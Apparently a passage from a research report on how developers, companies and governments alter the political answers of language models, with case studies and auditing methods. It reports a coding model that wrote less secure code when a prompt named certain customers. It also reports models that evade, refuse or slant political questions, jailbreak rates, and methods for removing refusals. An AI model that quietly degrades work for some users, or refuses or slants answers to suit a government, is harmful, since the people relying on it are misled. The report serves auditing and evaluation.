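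Perplexity then needed answers, each with a chain of reasoning in R1's style, which the company called one of its biggest challenges. It never disclosed exactly where the answers and reasoning came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. That is a serious gap for an auditor, because someone decided through those 40,000 answers what the model should say about Taiwan or Xinjiang.

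Perplexity tested the result on a set of more than 1,000 examples it had put together in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether each answer was evasive or overly sanitised. They rated every answer from R1 1776 as uncensored, while the original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive questions, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5% and GPT-4o none.

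A change from 85% to zero is too large to be explained by lenient judges. Still, Perplexity chose the training topics, wrote the test and organised the judging. It promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in *R1 1776*, the description published with the model, but the test measured evasion and could not show that the answers were true.

Perplexity also claimed that retraining hadn't harmed the model's reasoning, and the evidence for this claim is better. On three standard tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, the scores of R1 1776 and the original model differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard school mathematics problems, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%, a difference of about a third of one problem. These tests measure general ability, so they don't show whether the model reasons well about the political subjects Perplexity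 retrained it on.

The hardware needed for retraining depends mostly on the size of the model. Adjusting all the weights usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model of R1's size, 671 billion parameters, would need nearly 11 terabytes, or more than 130 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Featherless AI's *Qwen3 4B Instruct China Uncensored* describes a version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen that a single Hugging Face user fine-tuned on a ready-made dataset called GreatFirewall-DPO. One graphics card is enough to fine-tune a model of that size with an adapter.

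Changes made by fine-tuning, like weight edits, are passed on when the model's files are copied. Hugging Face lists 11 further fine-tuned models and 12 compressed versions made from R1 1776. Perplexity gave its model a distinct name and said what it had changed, but a deployer of a later version might do neither.

### Whether "uncensored" means neutral

Perplexity called its model both uncensored and unbiased, as if one followed from the other. That is reasonable for factual questions, since correcting a model that denies a documented massacre makes it more accurate, whatever anyone's politics. But many of the questions Chinese models avoid are not purely factual. Whether Taiwan ought to be independent has no factual answer, so a deployer who trains the model to stop avoiding the question has to choose what it should say instead.

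Nous Research, an American company that fine-tunes open-weight models, makes that choice openly. Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presents a version of Qwen3.8-27B retrained to "reinforce Western values". The company tested the model on 803 prompts in seven categories, including democracy, freedom of expression, and state versus free market. For each prompt, the company took two to four required facts from a source article, and a grading model checked whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted them. The grading model also looked for phrases that adopted the Chinese government's account. After retraining, the share of answers with such phrases fell from 22% to 0.9%, and the average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5.

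Both results are improvements by the test's own standard, but the propaganda score counts only the Chinese government's line. A model that repeated the US government's position on every question could get a perfect score of zero, so the score does not measure neutrality. The choice of required facts also matters, because they all come from English-language articles. The retrained model still misses many of those facts, so removing a government's framing does not by itself make answers complete.

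Western models also refuse some political requests, so they are not a neutral baseline. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models, nearly all of them American, for political criticism. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of those about freer countries. Two models refused no requests. "Uncensored" is therefore best read as a claim about particular questions and a particular censor, and an auditor should ask the deployer which questions it tested and whose censorship it was testing for.

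### Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder and the security of its code

Retraining a model to change its politics may also change its behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated. In October 2026, Hirundo released a "Westernized" version of Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's coding model. The company calls its method behavioural unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove one behaviour and keep the model's other abilities. On Hirundo's own benchmark of 500 questions, 46.6% of the original model's answers counted as censored, biased or propagandistic, compared with 4.0% of the retrained model's.

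Two American firms, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen, had reported that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a subject or customer that Beijing opposes. Hirundo then ran a stricter test, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026). Hirundo asked the original and the retrained model to build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the phrase in the system prompt that named the customer. Automated software then attacked each finished app. For most customers, each model built 190 apps.

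With the original model, the attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. An instruction to write secure code did not help. With it, 74% of the US contractor's apps were open to attack, compared with 59% of the neutral customer's. Naming a customer in a system prompt can therefore have an effect that a further instruction does not cancel.

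After the retraining, none of the three gaps was statistically significant, and on ten other programming tasks the model produced working apps about as often as before. Luria concludes that the weakness was in the weights and that removing the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party fixed it. The first conclusion is well supported, because Hirundo ran the model itself with no outside service. The second is less certain, because any extra training can change how a model writes code. Attributing the weakness to the political alignment would require comparing the retrained model with a copy trained just as long on something unrelated.

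The gaps may also have shrunk without disappearing. With 190 apps on each side, a difference of less than about ten percentage points would usually not be statistically significant, and the original gap between the two contractors was only 11 points. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. Another comparison in Hirundo's appendix, between the US contractor and a neutral customer, still showed a significant gap after retraining. Hirundo had tested one model on one task, chosen because it showed the clearest gap among 11, and by 1 November nobody outside the company had repeated the study. Hirundo says it cannot tell whether anyone introduced the weakness on purpose.

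### Continued pretraining on state media

Fine-tuning shows a model how to answer. In continued pretraining, the deployer instead continues the model's original training by having it predict more raw text, and the model learns the claims and phrases that recur in that text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using text from a government.

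They started with the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text: newspaper articles scripted by the central government, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. Each copy then received the same standard chat training in English. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

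After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also raised the figure, but by less, so part of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind and part from the government's scripting. The measure records how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

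The change in individual answers could be large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 ordinary state-media articles described China as a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted articles called it a democracy.

The smaller experiment needs little computing. If an article takes up 2,000 tokens, 6,400 articles come to 12.8 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 10¹⁸ operations, or a few hours on one data-centre chip. Collecting the text and redoing the chat training are larger tasks, though a government already owns plenty of suitable text.

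The method is imprecise, however. Training on Chinese text also shifted the answers in other languages, including English. The shift was strongest in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose scripts share characters or tokens with Chinese. The slant also survived the English chat training, so a deployer can't count on ordinary chat training to remove it later.

Waight and colleagues caution that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles the training of commercial models. That matters less for deployers, who can repeat the same training on an open-weight model. A more important limit is that Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on little Chinese text. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but a model already trained on a great deal of Chinese, such as Qwen, might need far more than 6,400 articles to change as much.

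They ran the experiment to explain a pattern that can arise without a deployer. In a widely used collection of training text, they traced 1.64% of the Chinese documents to state-coordinated media, and up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Commercial American models also answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. A pro-government slant that appears in only one language may therefore come from the base model.

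### The methods side by side

The order of effort is approximate, since fine-tuning a small model can take less effort than finding a good steering vector for a large one. Deployers can combine methods, for example by removing a refusal with fine-tuning and then setting the tone of the new answers with a system prompt.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | How long it lasts | Precision | Trace |
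|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text sent to the model | Minutes of writing | Until someone edits it | Low to moderate; can spill into unrelated answers | None in the model's files; the prompt itself, if published or logged |
| Filter | The software around the model | Low; a word list or a small second model | Until someone switches it off | Exact on words, poor on meaning; a model-based filter adds its own slant | Canned replies or errors that vanish when the model runs alone |
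| Choice of documents | The search software and its collection | Gathering and updating documents | Until the collection changes | High by topic; weak against trained refusals | Cited sources; omissions are hard to see |
| Steering | The running model's activations | Thousands of test prompts, then almost nothing | As long as the software applies it; can vary by user | Good for refusals, uneven for slant | None in the model's weights; a small separate file |
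| Direct weight edit | The weights | Finding the direction, then brief arithmetic | Permanent in that copy and its derivatives | Similar to steering, but the same for every user | Changed weights, visible beside the original |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a developer's tuning service | Writing the answers; from one graphics card to over a hundred chips | Permanent in that copy and its derivatives | Good on the topics trained; side effects elsewhere | Changed weights or an adapter file; training data, if kept |
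| Continued pretraining | The weights | Collecting text and redoing the chat training | Permanent, and can survive later chat training | Low; spreads across topics and languages | Changed weights; the text collection, if kept |

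## Government-backed models adjusted to official values

A government that wants its own AI model usually adapts someone else's because of the cost. Some governments want one because of language. Singapore's digital minister has said that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours, as Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence*, a study by the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and propaganda. Other governments want a model that follows a religion, a legal code or their own position on a disputed matter. The label "sovereign AI" covers all of these aims, so an auditor cannot tell from the label whether anyone has changed a model's politics.

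The evidence for such changes varies in quality. "Measured" means someone outside the project questioned the model and published the results. "Officially stated" means a company or government involved in the project announced the change. "Unnamed sources", the weakest grade, means a journalist reported the claim without identifying the people who made it.

| Model | Starting model | Who adapted it | The state's part | Known method | Evidence of a political change |
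|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NurAI (Malaysia) | DeepSeek V3, though accounts differ | Zetrix AI, with DeepSeek staff | Malaysian endorsement; Chinese provincial money | Material from Islamic scholars; details unpublished | Religious values: officially stated and measured. Chinese line: measured, intent unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe (China) | DeepSeek-R1 | Huawei and Zhejiang University | Content rules that models must meet | Further training on 1,000 Huawei chips | Officially stated |
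| ABEJA-Qwen2.5 (Japan) | Qwen2.5 | ABEJA | Ministry grants to the company | Adaptation to Japanese | Chinese line measured; no sign of a deliberate change |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 (Singapore) | Qwen3 | AI Singapore | Government backing | Further training | Chinese line measured in some languages; no sign of a deliberate change |
| K2-Think (UAE) | Qwen2.5 | A university in Abu Dhabi | Founded the university; no role in the answers documented | Further training on worked solutions and on problems with checkable answers | Measured on one subject, cause unknown |
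| Several Indian models | DeepSeek | Indian technology companies | None documented | Unknown | Measured on one subject, cause unknown |
| ChatGPT for the UAE | A closed OpenAI model | OpenAI, with G42 | The government is the intended user | Fine-tuning | Unnamed sources |
| America.gov (US) | Gemini and Grok, both closed | The White House's design studio | The government built it and runs it | Unknown | Changed answers measured, cause unknown |

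The China Media Project ran all the tests of the Japanese, Singaporean, Emirati and Indian models. For *Guided Intelligence*, its researchers opened a fresh chat for each question, asked it three times if the first answer left them in doubt, and judged the replies by reading them. This method can show that a model gave a certain answer, but not how often it would. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the study.

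Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found none completely free of Chinese "information guidance", the Communist Party's policy of shaping public opinion by both selecting and suppressing information. All ten companies either were Chinese or had built on Chinese models, so the study doesn't show how an American or European model would have done by the same standard.

### NurAI

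Zetrix AI, a Malaysian company that runs online services for the government, launched NurAI in August 2025 as the first large language model aligned with Shariah, or Islamic law. It answers questions in Malay, Indonesian, Arabic and English on topics from food to legal problems. A board of Islamic scholars and clerics from Malaysia, Indonesia, Brunei and elsewhere helps shape it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Zetrix unveils AI chatbot for Muslims with DeepSeek's knowhow*.

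Malaysia's deputy prime minister praised NurAI at its launch. A month later, Zetrix signed a letter of intent with the Prime Minister's Department, according to the company's announcement, *Malaysia and Zetrix AI Partner to Build Global Standards* (PR Newswire, 2025). The letter sets out a plan for JAKIM, the government department that certifies products as halal, to guide NurAI's certification and ethical standards and have an official channel on it for religious rulings. It does not show that JAKIM has checked any of NurAI's answers.

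China takes part in the project through Guangxi, a province on the Vietnamese border that wants to distribute Chinese AI across South-East Asia. In April 2025, an investment company owned by the provincial government opened a joint AI centre with Zetrix near Kuala Lumpur. Zetrix says Guangxi provided 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) for the venture, according to a China Media Project article. The special fund for the province's AI plans is only 3.3 billion yuan, according to the same article, so the larger figure may include bank or private money.

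NurAI's religious values are easy to find. When testers asked in English and Malay how a member of the LGBT community could protect their rights, it replied that Islamic teachings forbid this and recommended gradual repentance. It listed rights to education, employment, healthcare and safety, but left out freedom of expression. Same-sex relationships are a crime in Malaysia, and Zetrix advertises Islamic guidance, so the answer fits both the law and the product. When the testers asked about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on LGBT rights, the answer depended on the language. In English, NurAI stressed the community's suffering, while in Malay and Indonesian it urged LGBT people to reform themselves.

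NurAI favoured the Chinese government in its answers about China, though Zetrix did not advertise this. When asked in Malay about human rights in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, it gave a version of Beijing's position in all three attempts. One reply repeated the Chinese government's description of allegations of abuse there as the "biggest lie of the century". When asked in Malay or Indonesian about China's international reputation, it mentioned only good points. It also refused to recommend any Uyghur cultural programme, warning that involvement with certain groups might have "security implications".

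Some answers combined the two sets of values. In Malay, NurAI rejected a question about supporting Taiwan's democracy as contrary to an Islamic perspective that recognises the One-China principle. Asked whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, it gave the Islamic view that one should not label people hastily without knowing the facts. A user who trusts NurAI on prayer or inheritance can't tell that its answer about Taiwan probably did not come from Islamic scholars.

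NurAI's most likely base is a DeepSeek model, though the evidence is indirect. NurAI gave balanced information when asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the testers typed "it's own country" instead, the answer was that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Questions in Chinese also produced DeepSeek's usual answers. One would expect this if Zetrix had trained a DeepSeek model on a limited range of examples that didn't cover unfamiliar wording.

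Accounts of NurAI's origin differ. Colville and colleagues describe it as built on the V3 model itself. Free Malaysia Today reports that Zetrix used approaches that V3 had popularised, and that DeepSeek worked with the Malaysian team to build the model's own architecture. If the second account is right, the Chinese line may have come from training text or from answers that a DeepSeek model generated. Zetrix has not published NurAI's weights, so outsiders cannot compare them with V3's to settle the question.

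Some of the slant may also have come from the documents NurAI used. When asked about China's human rights reputation, it repeatedly cited an article from Antara, an Indonesian news agency that has a content agreement with Chinese state media. When the China Media Project asked again on 11 December 2025, about two weeks after its first test, the answers were much more balanced and included information from CNN and Voice of America. Zetrix may have changed the sources, or NurAI's search may have found different articles, neither of which would require retraining.

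Colville and colleagues saw a similar effect in Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Without internet access, it stayed close to the Chinese government's line on religious freedom and on Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website, which can search the web, gave balanced answers on both.

It is also unclear whether anyone at Zetrix wanted the chatbot to follow the Chinese government's line. Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs, so a company selling a chatbot to Muslims has a commercial reason to avoid Beijing's account of Xinjiang. But Malaysian governments have been careful not to anger China over the issue. The China Media Project found that some answers switched between Chinese and international viewpoints from one attempt to the next. It left the question of intent open, though it considered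 the local treatment of human rights deliberate.

NurAI shows that a developer can add one set of values to a model without displacing another. Adding the religious guidance took scholars, source texts and an announced purpose, but nobody in Malaysia had to decide to include the Chinese political line. Removing that line would have been a separate job, and Colville and colleagues point out that it takes time, money and a knowledge of China that most developers lack.

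### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Chinese regulators require companies to make their AI models reflect "socialist values" before releasing them to the public. In September 2025, Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 that it had altered with Zhejiang University. Baptista reports for Reuters that Huawei used 1,000 of its own Ascend chips and described the model as "nearly 100% successful" in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics.

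The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*, which carries the same story, reports that DeepSeek had no apparent involvement. DeepSeek-R1-Safe is therefore a clear and openly announced case of changing a model's politics. Seven months earlier, Perplexity had trained the same R1 in the opposite direction to make R1 1776.

The model was made by training R1 further. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, reports that it blocked nearly 100% of threats across 14 common types and had a success rate of over 40% against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a forbidden request. If the second figure is the share of jailbreaks the model blocked, up to 60% got through, and the nearly 100% figure would apply only to direct requests.

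Both figures come from the project itself and leave out most of what an auditor would need. The blocking rate of nearly 100% covers threats such as toxic speech and incitement to crime as well as politics, so it doesn't give a rate for political questions alone. It also doesn't show how much Huawei changed the model, because the original R1 already censored most sensitive questions in Perplexity's test. A blocking rate also means little without knowing how often the model refuses harmless questions, as García-Ferrero and colleagues' steering tests showed.

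Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe shares its name with a different altered version of R1, described in the March 2025 paper *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. Its researchers worked on the full 671-billion-parameter model and on six smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from Qwen and Llama. They gave the smaller ones names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-Safe. Anyone who wants to test Huawei's claims therefore has to check who published the files.

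### Adapting the language and keeping the politics

A model can become fluent in a new language while its answers on politics stay much the same. The clearest example is a Japanese-language model that ABEJA made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which Colville and colleagues tested. ABEJA, a listed company backed by Google and Nvidia, aims to build small models that outperform those of OpenAI and Alibaba in Japanese and run offline in factories and offices. Japan's economy ministry has given it 100 million yen (about $647,000) to develop new AI models, but Colville and colleagues don't say whether that money paid for the model they tested.

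The testers asked about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims under the name Diaoyu. When the question used only the Japanese name, the model's answer acknowledged Japan's presence there, but when the question also included the Chinese name, the answer described the islands as Chinese territory since ancient times. It is very unlikely that Japan's government wanted that answer or that ABEJA trained the model to give it. The model's answer to a question in Japanese about Xinjiang listed the allegations next to the Chinese government's denials. One reply described the model as a product of Alibaba Cloud that was inclined to support China's official position.

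A quick check of the base model might have missed this. Qwen2.5 can discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, and Colville and colleagues at first thought it was almost free of political control. But it followed the Party's line on other subjects, such as religious freedom and human rights in Tibet. A developer who asked only about Tiananmen before improving the model's Japanese would unknowingly pass on the Party's line on those subjects.

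Singapore's SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is a national project with a similar purpose. One version, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, is built on Qwen3. Colville and colleagues found that this version reproduced Chinese propaganda in some languages but not others, an inconsistency they call dramatic. They give no scores and don't name the languages.

The inconsistency may come entirely from the base model. Qwen3's English answers aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The SEA-LION test also used a compressed, 8-bit copy, and Colville and colleagues warn that compression has sometimes restored Chinese censorship in models that other developers had retrained to remove it. Their result is a reason to test each language separately, but it is not evidence that Singapore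 adjusted the model's politics.

Language training can still change a model's politics by accident, as Waight and colleagues showed in an experiment with random Chinese web pages. Millions of pages collected in Malay, Arabic or Kazakh will include whatever the press in those languages tends to report. An auditor who finds a shift in political defaults after language training has found a real change, but needs further evidence, such as a brief to the contractor or a set of political examples, to show that anyone intended it.

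Wide use of a foreign model shows even less. A Russian research firm estimated that Chinese models are the most often deployed in Russia, and start-ups in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria have built chatbots on Chinese models. Many of these projects may have needed only a cheap model that runs on their own computers.

### Answers that protect the adapter's own government

Two cases look different, because the answers favoured a government that the Chinese developer had no obvious reason to protect. One involves K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 by the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which Abu Dhabi's government founded. Its technical report, *K2-Think: A Parameter-Efficient Reasoning System* (2025), describes further training on long worked solutions, followed by rewards for answers that software can check. Colville and colleagues asked the model about prisons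 that the UAE ran in Yemen, where Al Jazeera had reported mass torture in 2018. The English answer gave the facts. The Arabic answer described the same information as unreliable, noted that the UAE government denies wrongdoing, and called for allegations to be investigated "objectively".

Colville and colleagues present this as a country using Chinese technology for its own information control, and note that the model's rhetoric resembled the Chinese government's. That reading is plausible, but their test doesn't establish it. Arabic text about the Yemen war probably includes a lot of official Emirati and allied coverage, so an unaltered Qwen2.5 might give the same answer. K2-Think's weights are public, so anyone can ask both models the question in Arabic. If Qwen2.5's answer gives the facts and K2-Think's casts doubt on them, the change happened in the UAE. Even that wouldn't show whether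 officials asked for the change, university staff anticipated their wishes, or it was a side effect of the new training text.

The evidence from India is weaker. In early 2025, Indian technology companies built models on DeepSeek that refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. Colville and colleagues also count this as local information control. However, they report no government role, and the refusals could be inherited from DeepSeek's own models, which avoid many political questions. A useful test would again be to compare the adapted models with the original, using questions about Modi and the leaders of several other countries.

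In both cases, "measured" therefore means only that testers saw the answers. Those answers are better evidence of what users received than of what any government did.

### The UAE's version of ChatGPT

A government that wants to adapt a closed model needs its developer's cooperation. In February 2026, the American news outlet Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with the AI group G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The partners were still working out the details at the time, so outsiders had no finished model to test.

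OpenAI officials told Semafor that the fine-tuned version is for use by the UAE's government. Unnamed people familiar with the project said this version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. According to someone involved in the work, the UAE would like the chatbot's political answers to match the monarchy's views, but that wish does not show that OpenAI has agreed to it.

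OpenAI published a general statement, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day. It says localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". It also promises that if the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected answer will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, and that OpenAI will identify any information it adds. Its example of an open localisation project is a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. The statement does not mention the UAE.

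The statement may not rule out what Semafor's source described, because OpenAI makes these particular promises for services it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, and a version for government staff may fall outside them. OpenAI's broader rules, which cover every deployment, prohibit uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation and eroding participation in civic processes. An assistant that gave civil servants the monarchy's view of a regional dispute might not break any of these rules.

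Ordinary users in the UAE will still have the global ChatGPT. Semafor reports that OpenAI plans to adjust it where Emirati law prohibits certain content and to tell users when it does. Legal restrictions disclosed this way are easier to check than a political outlook trained into a model without notice.

### America.gov

The best-documented change in a government chatbot happened publicly over about a day. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, which answers questions using material from about 29,000 government websites. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), the White House's National Design Studio built it and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said the chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and Google confirmed its involvement.

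On the day America.gov launched, the Associated Press asked its chatbot about several of President Trump's claims. The chatbot said official sources did not show widespread fraud that changed the result of the 2020 election, which Trump says he won. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and cited the constitutional limit of two elected terms. The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot said it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*).

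Journalists at Axios saw the same reversal on a wider set of questions. On launch day, a Tuesday, the chatbot answered that Joe Biden had won in 2020 and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and it contradicted the president's account of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. At about 9:15 the next morning, it refused to answer questions on all three subjects. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, while a colleague in Arkansas was still told that Biden had won. The original answers had returned by the time the Axios article, *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026), went online that afternoon.

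Despite its refusals, the chatbot still gave some answers that embarrassed the president. On 30 September, it declined to analyse past elections but rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A week later it was still declining some questions about Trump. *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words* (Schrader, 2026) reports that it called the sitting president "a private individual" when asked whether anyone had ever sued him over art.

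Nobody outside the project knows what caused the changes. The tests in the Associated Press story can't show whether the White House made the chatbot stop answering, as Fortune's headline on the story says. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated", and the GSA did not immediately answer questions about its guardrails. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, suggested three harmless explanations to Axios. A question may be so close to the limit of what counts as political that the response varies by chance. Gemini and Grok may treat the question differently. The site may also reuse a stored answer for up to two hours, so two people could see different versions at the same time.

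Stored answers could explain the difference between New Jersey and Arkansas, but not why the chatbot began refusing. Chance is also a weak explanation for the Axios tests, because the chatbot began refusing three subjects overnight and resumed answering them all at the same time. A new instruction, a new filter or a switch from one model to the other would explain this better. In one refusal, the chatbot said it answers only questions about government services and official information, which sounds like a rule from a system prompt. Staff may have tightened such a rule to protect the president, or because they thought a service for passports and benefits should stay out of election disputes. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the pattern could be due to chance or could reflect guardrails that favour the president or his party.

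The dates and wording of the instructions would largely settle this, but they aren't public. When Axios asked about the instructions, the chatbot replied that it could not share or reconstruct them. The government can also change the answers more slowly, without altering the models, because the chatbot relies on federal web pages. If an agency rewrites its page on climate change, the chatbot's answer can change too.

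There is some doubt about which models the chatbot uses. One user reportedly got the reply "I am Qwen", although officials had named only Gemini and Grok. A model's statement about itself is poor evidence because it may repeat a name from its training text, though it can also be roughly right, as when ABEJA's model credited Alibaba Cloud. The reply could also have come from a Qwen-based filter or search tool running beside the two American models. One reply isn't enough to show which of these happened.

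## Measuring the change against the original model

An auditor who knows which model a deployer started from can put the same questions to both and compare the answers. *日本向けにファインチューニングされた中国系大規模言語モデルに北京の検閲は残るか？* (伊藤 and 高口, 2025) compared four models that developers had fine-tuned for Japan with their Chinese base models. When asked sensitive questions in Simplified Chinese, the Japanese versions avoided answering far less often than the originals, though some evasion remained, so the fine-tuning had changed the models whether or not anyone intended it. This is compatible with Colville and colleagues finding the Chinese government's line in ABEJA's model, since a model can answer more questions and still repeat a government's claims.

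### Matching the two models

The reference model should match the derivative in everything except the suspected change. It should have the same version, size and compression, and reasoning should be on in both models or off in both. The auditor then runs the two on the same computer with the same settings.

A commercial service is a poor substitute for the original model files. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tested four Chinese models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. CEIAS warns that these hosts may add their own system prompts or run fine-tuned versions, so its figures describe what OpenRouter's users receive and not necessarily how the base models behave.

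Small differences in the system prompt can matter too. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) added a line saying which country the company using the model was in. Some models answered more favourably to China when the line named mainland China than when it named the United States. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents usually made both refusals and official positions less common.

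An auditor who has the deployer's system prompt can test its effect by giving it to the original model. If the original then answers like the derivative, the prompt is enough to explain the change. If it doesn't, the cause is probably in the weights, a filter or the documents the service searches.

Running the original model twice also helps, because the two runs will disagree on some questions by chance. The derivative has to differ from the original by more than that to count as changed.

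### Writing the questions

The best-documented set of questions about Chinese politics is in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They took 145 subjects from three sources: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Every question is "Please tell me about" followed by a person, event, law or organisation.

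Thirty of the questions cover less sensitive subjects, such as China's charity law or the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and serve as a control. If a derivative refuses these as often as questions about Tiananmen Square, it may just be cautious or badly trained. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused the less sensitive questions much less often than the full set, which suggests that many of the other refusals were political.

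The question set covers nothing after June 2023, when Pan and Xu wrote it, and they advise other researchers to update it. They also kept the wording fixed, although they note that calling Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" instead of an artist may affect the answer. An auditor should word each question in several ways, including the careless ways users type, because one misplaced apostrophe changed NurAI's answer about Taiwan.

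Testing only known sensitive subjects also misses behavior the auditor didn't expect. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Ozerov found that some models, including American ones, used official Chinese terms for Taiwan in routine tasks. An auditor can cover more subjects by generating questions from Wikipedia topics, as *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* does. The test could also include translations, summaries and letters, since people use chatbots for these more than for questions about massacres.

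To find out what triggers a refusal, the auditor needs pairs of requests that differ in one respect. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Another experiment varied whether the request helped people to organise and whether it supported or opposed the government. Whether it helped people to organise had the larger effect. The models were more likely to refuse help with mobilising people even when the activity was peaceful and pro-government, which a test made up only of criticism would miss.

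### Testing each language separately

The models that Pan and Xu tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's country of origin made a bigger difference than the language of the question. CEIAS found a larger language effect with a different measure. It asked the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, plus Taiwan, which it analysed separately. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for irrelevant Chinese content, where a 2 meant that such content had displaced much of the answer. The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics.

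| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

GLM-5 would have seemed almost free of the problem if tested only in English. Qwen's low average hides a large difference between topics. When asked in English about a country's policy on Taiwan, Qwen scored 2 or 3 in 86% of cases, the highest share of the four models. If its average across ten topics is 14%, the other nine average only about 6%. Evaluators therefore need to break results down by topic as well as by language.

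A model may repeat China's official line more in another language than in Chinese. *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (China Media Project, 2025) reports a test that asked Qwen in three languages whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk. The English answers repeated the official line, while the Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how China manages public opinion. The test was preliminary and covered only one question, but it is a good reason not to guess which language will follow the official line most closely.

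Waight and colleagues found that American models vary by language too. Fortune reports that Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was the more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare the derivative's Malay answers with the original's Malay answers, because using the original's English answers would mix the effect of the language with the effect of the alteration.

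### Repeating the questions

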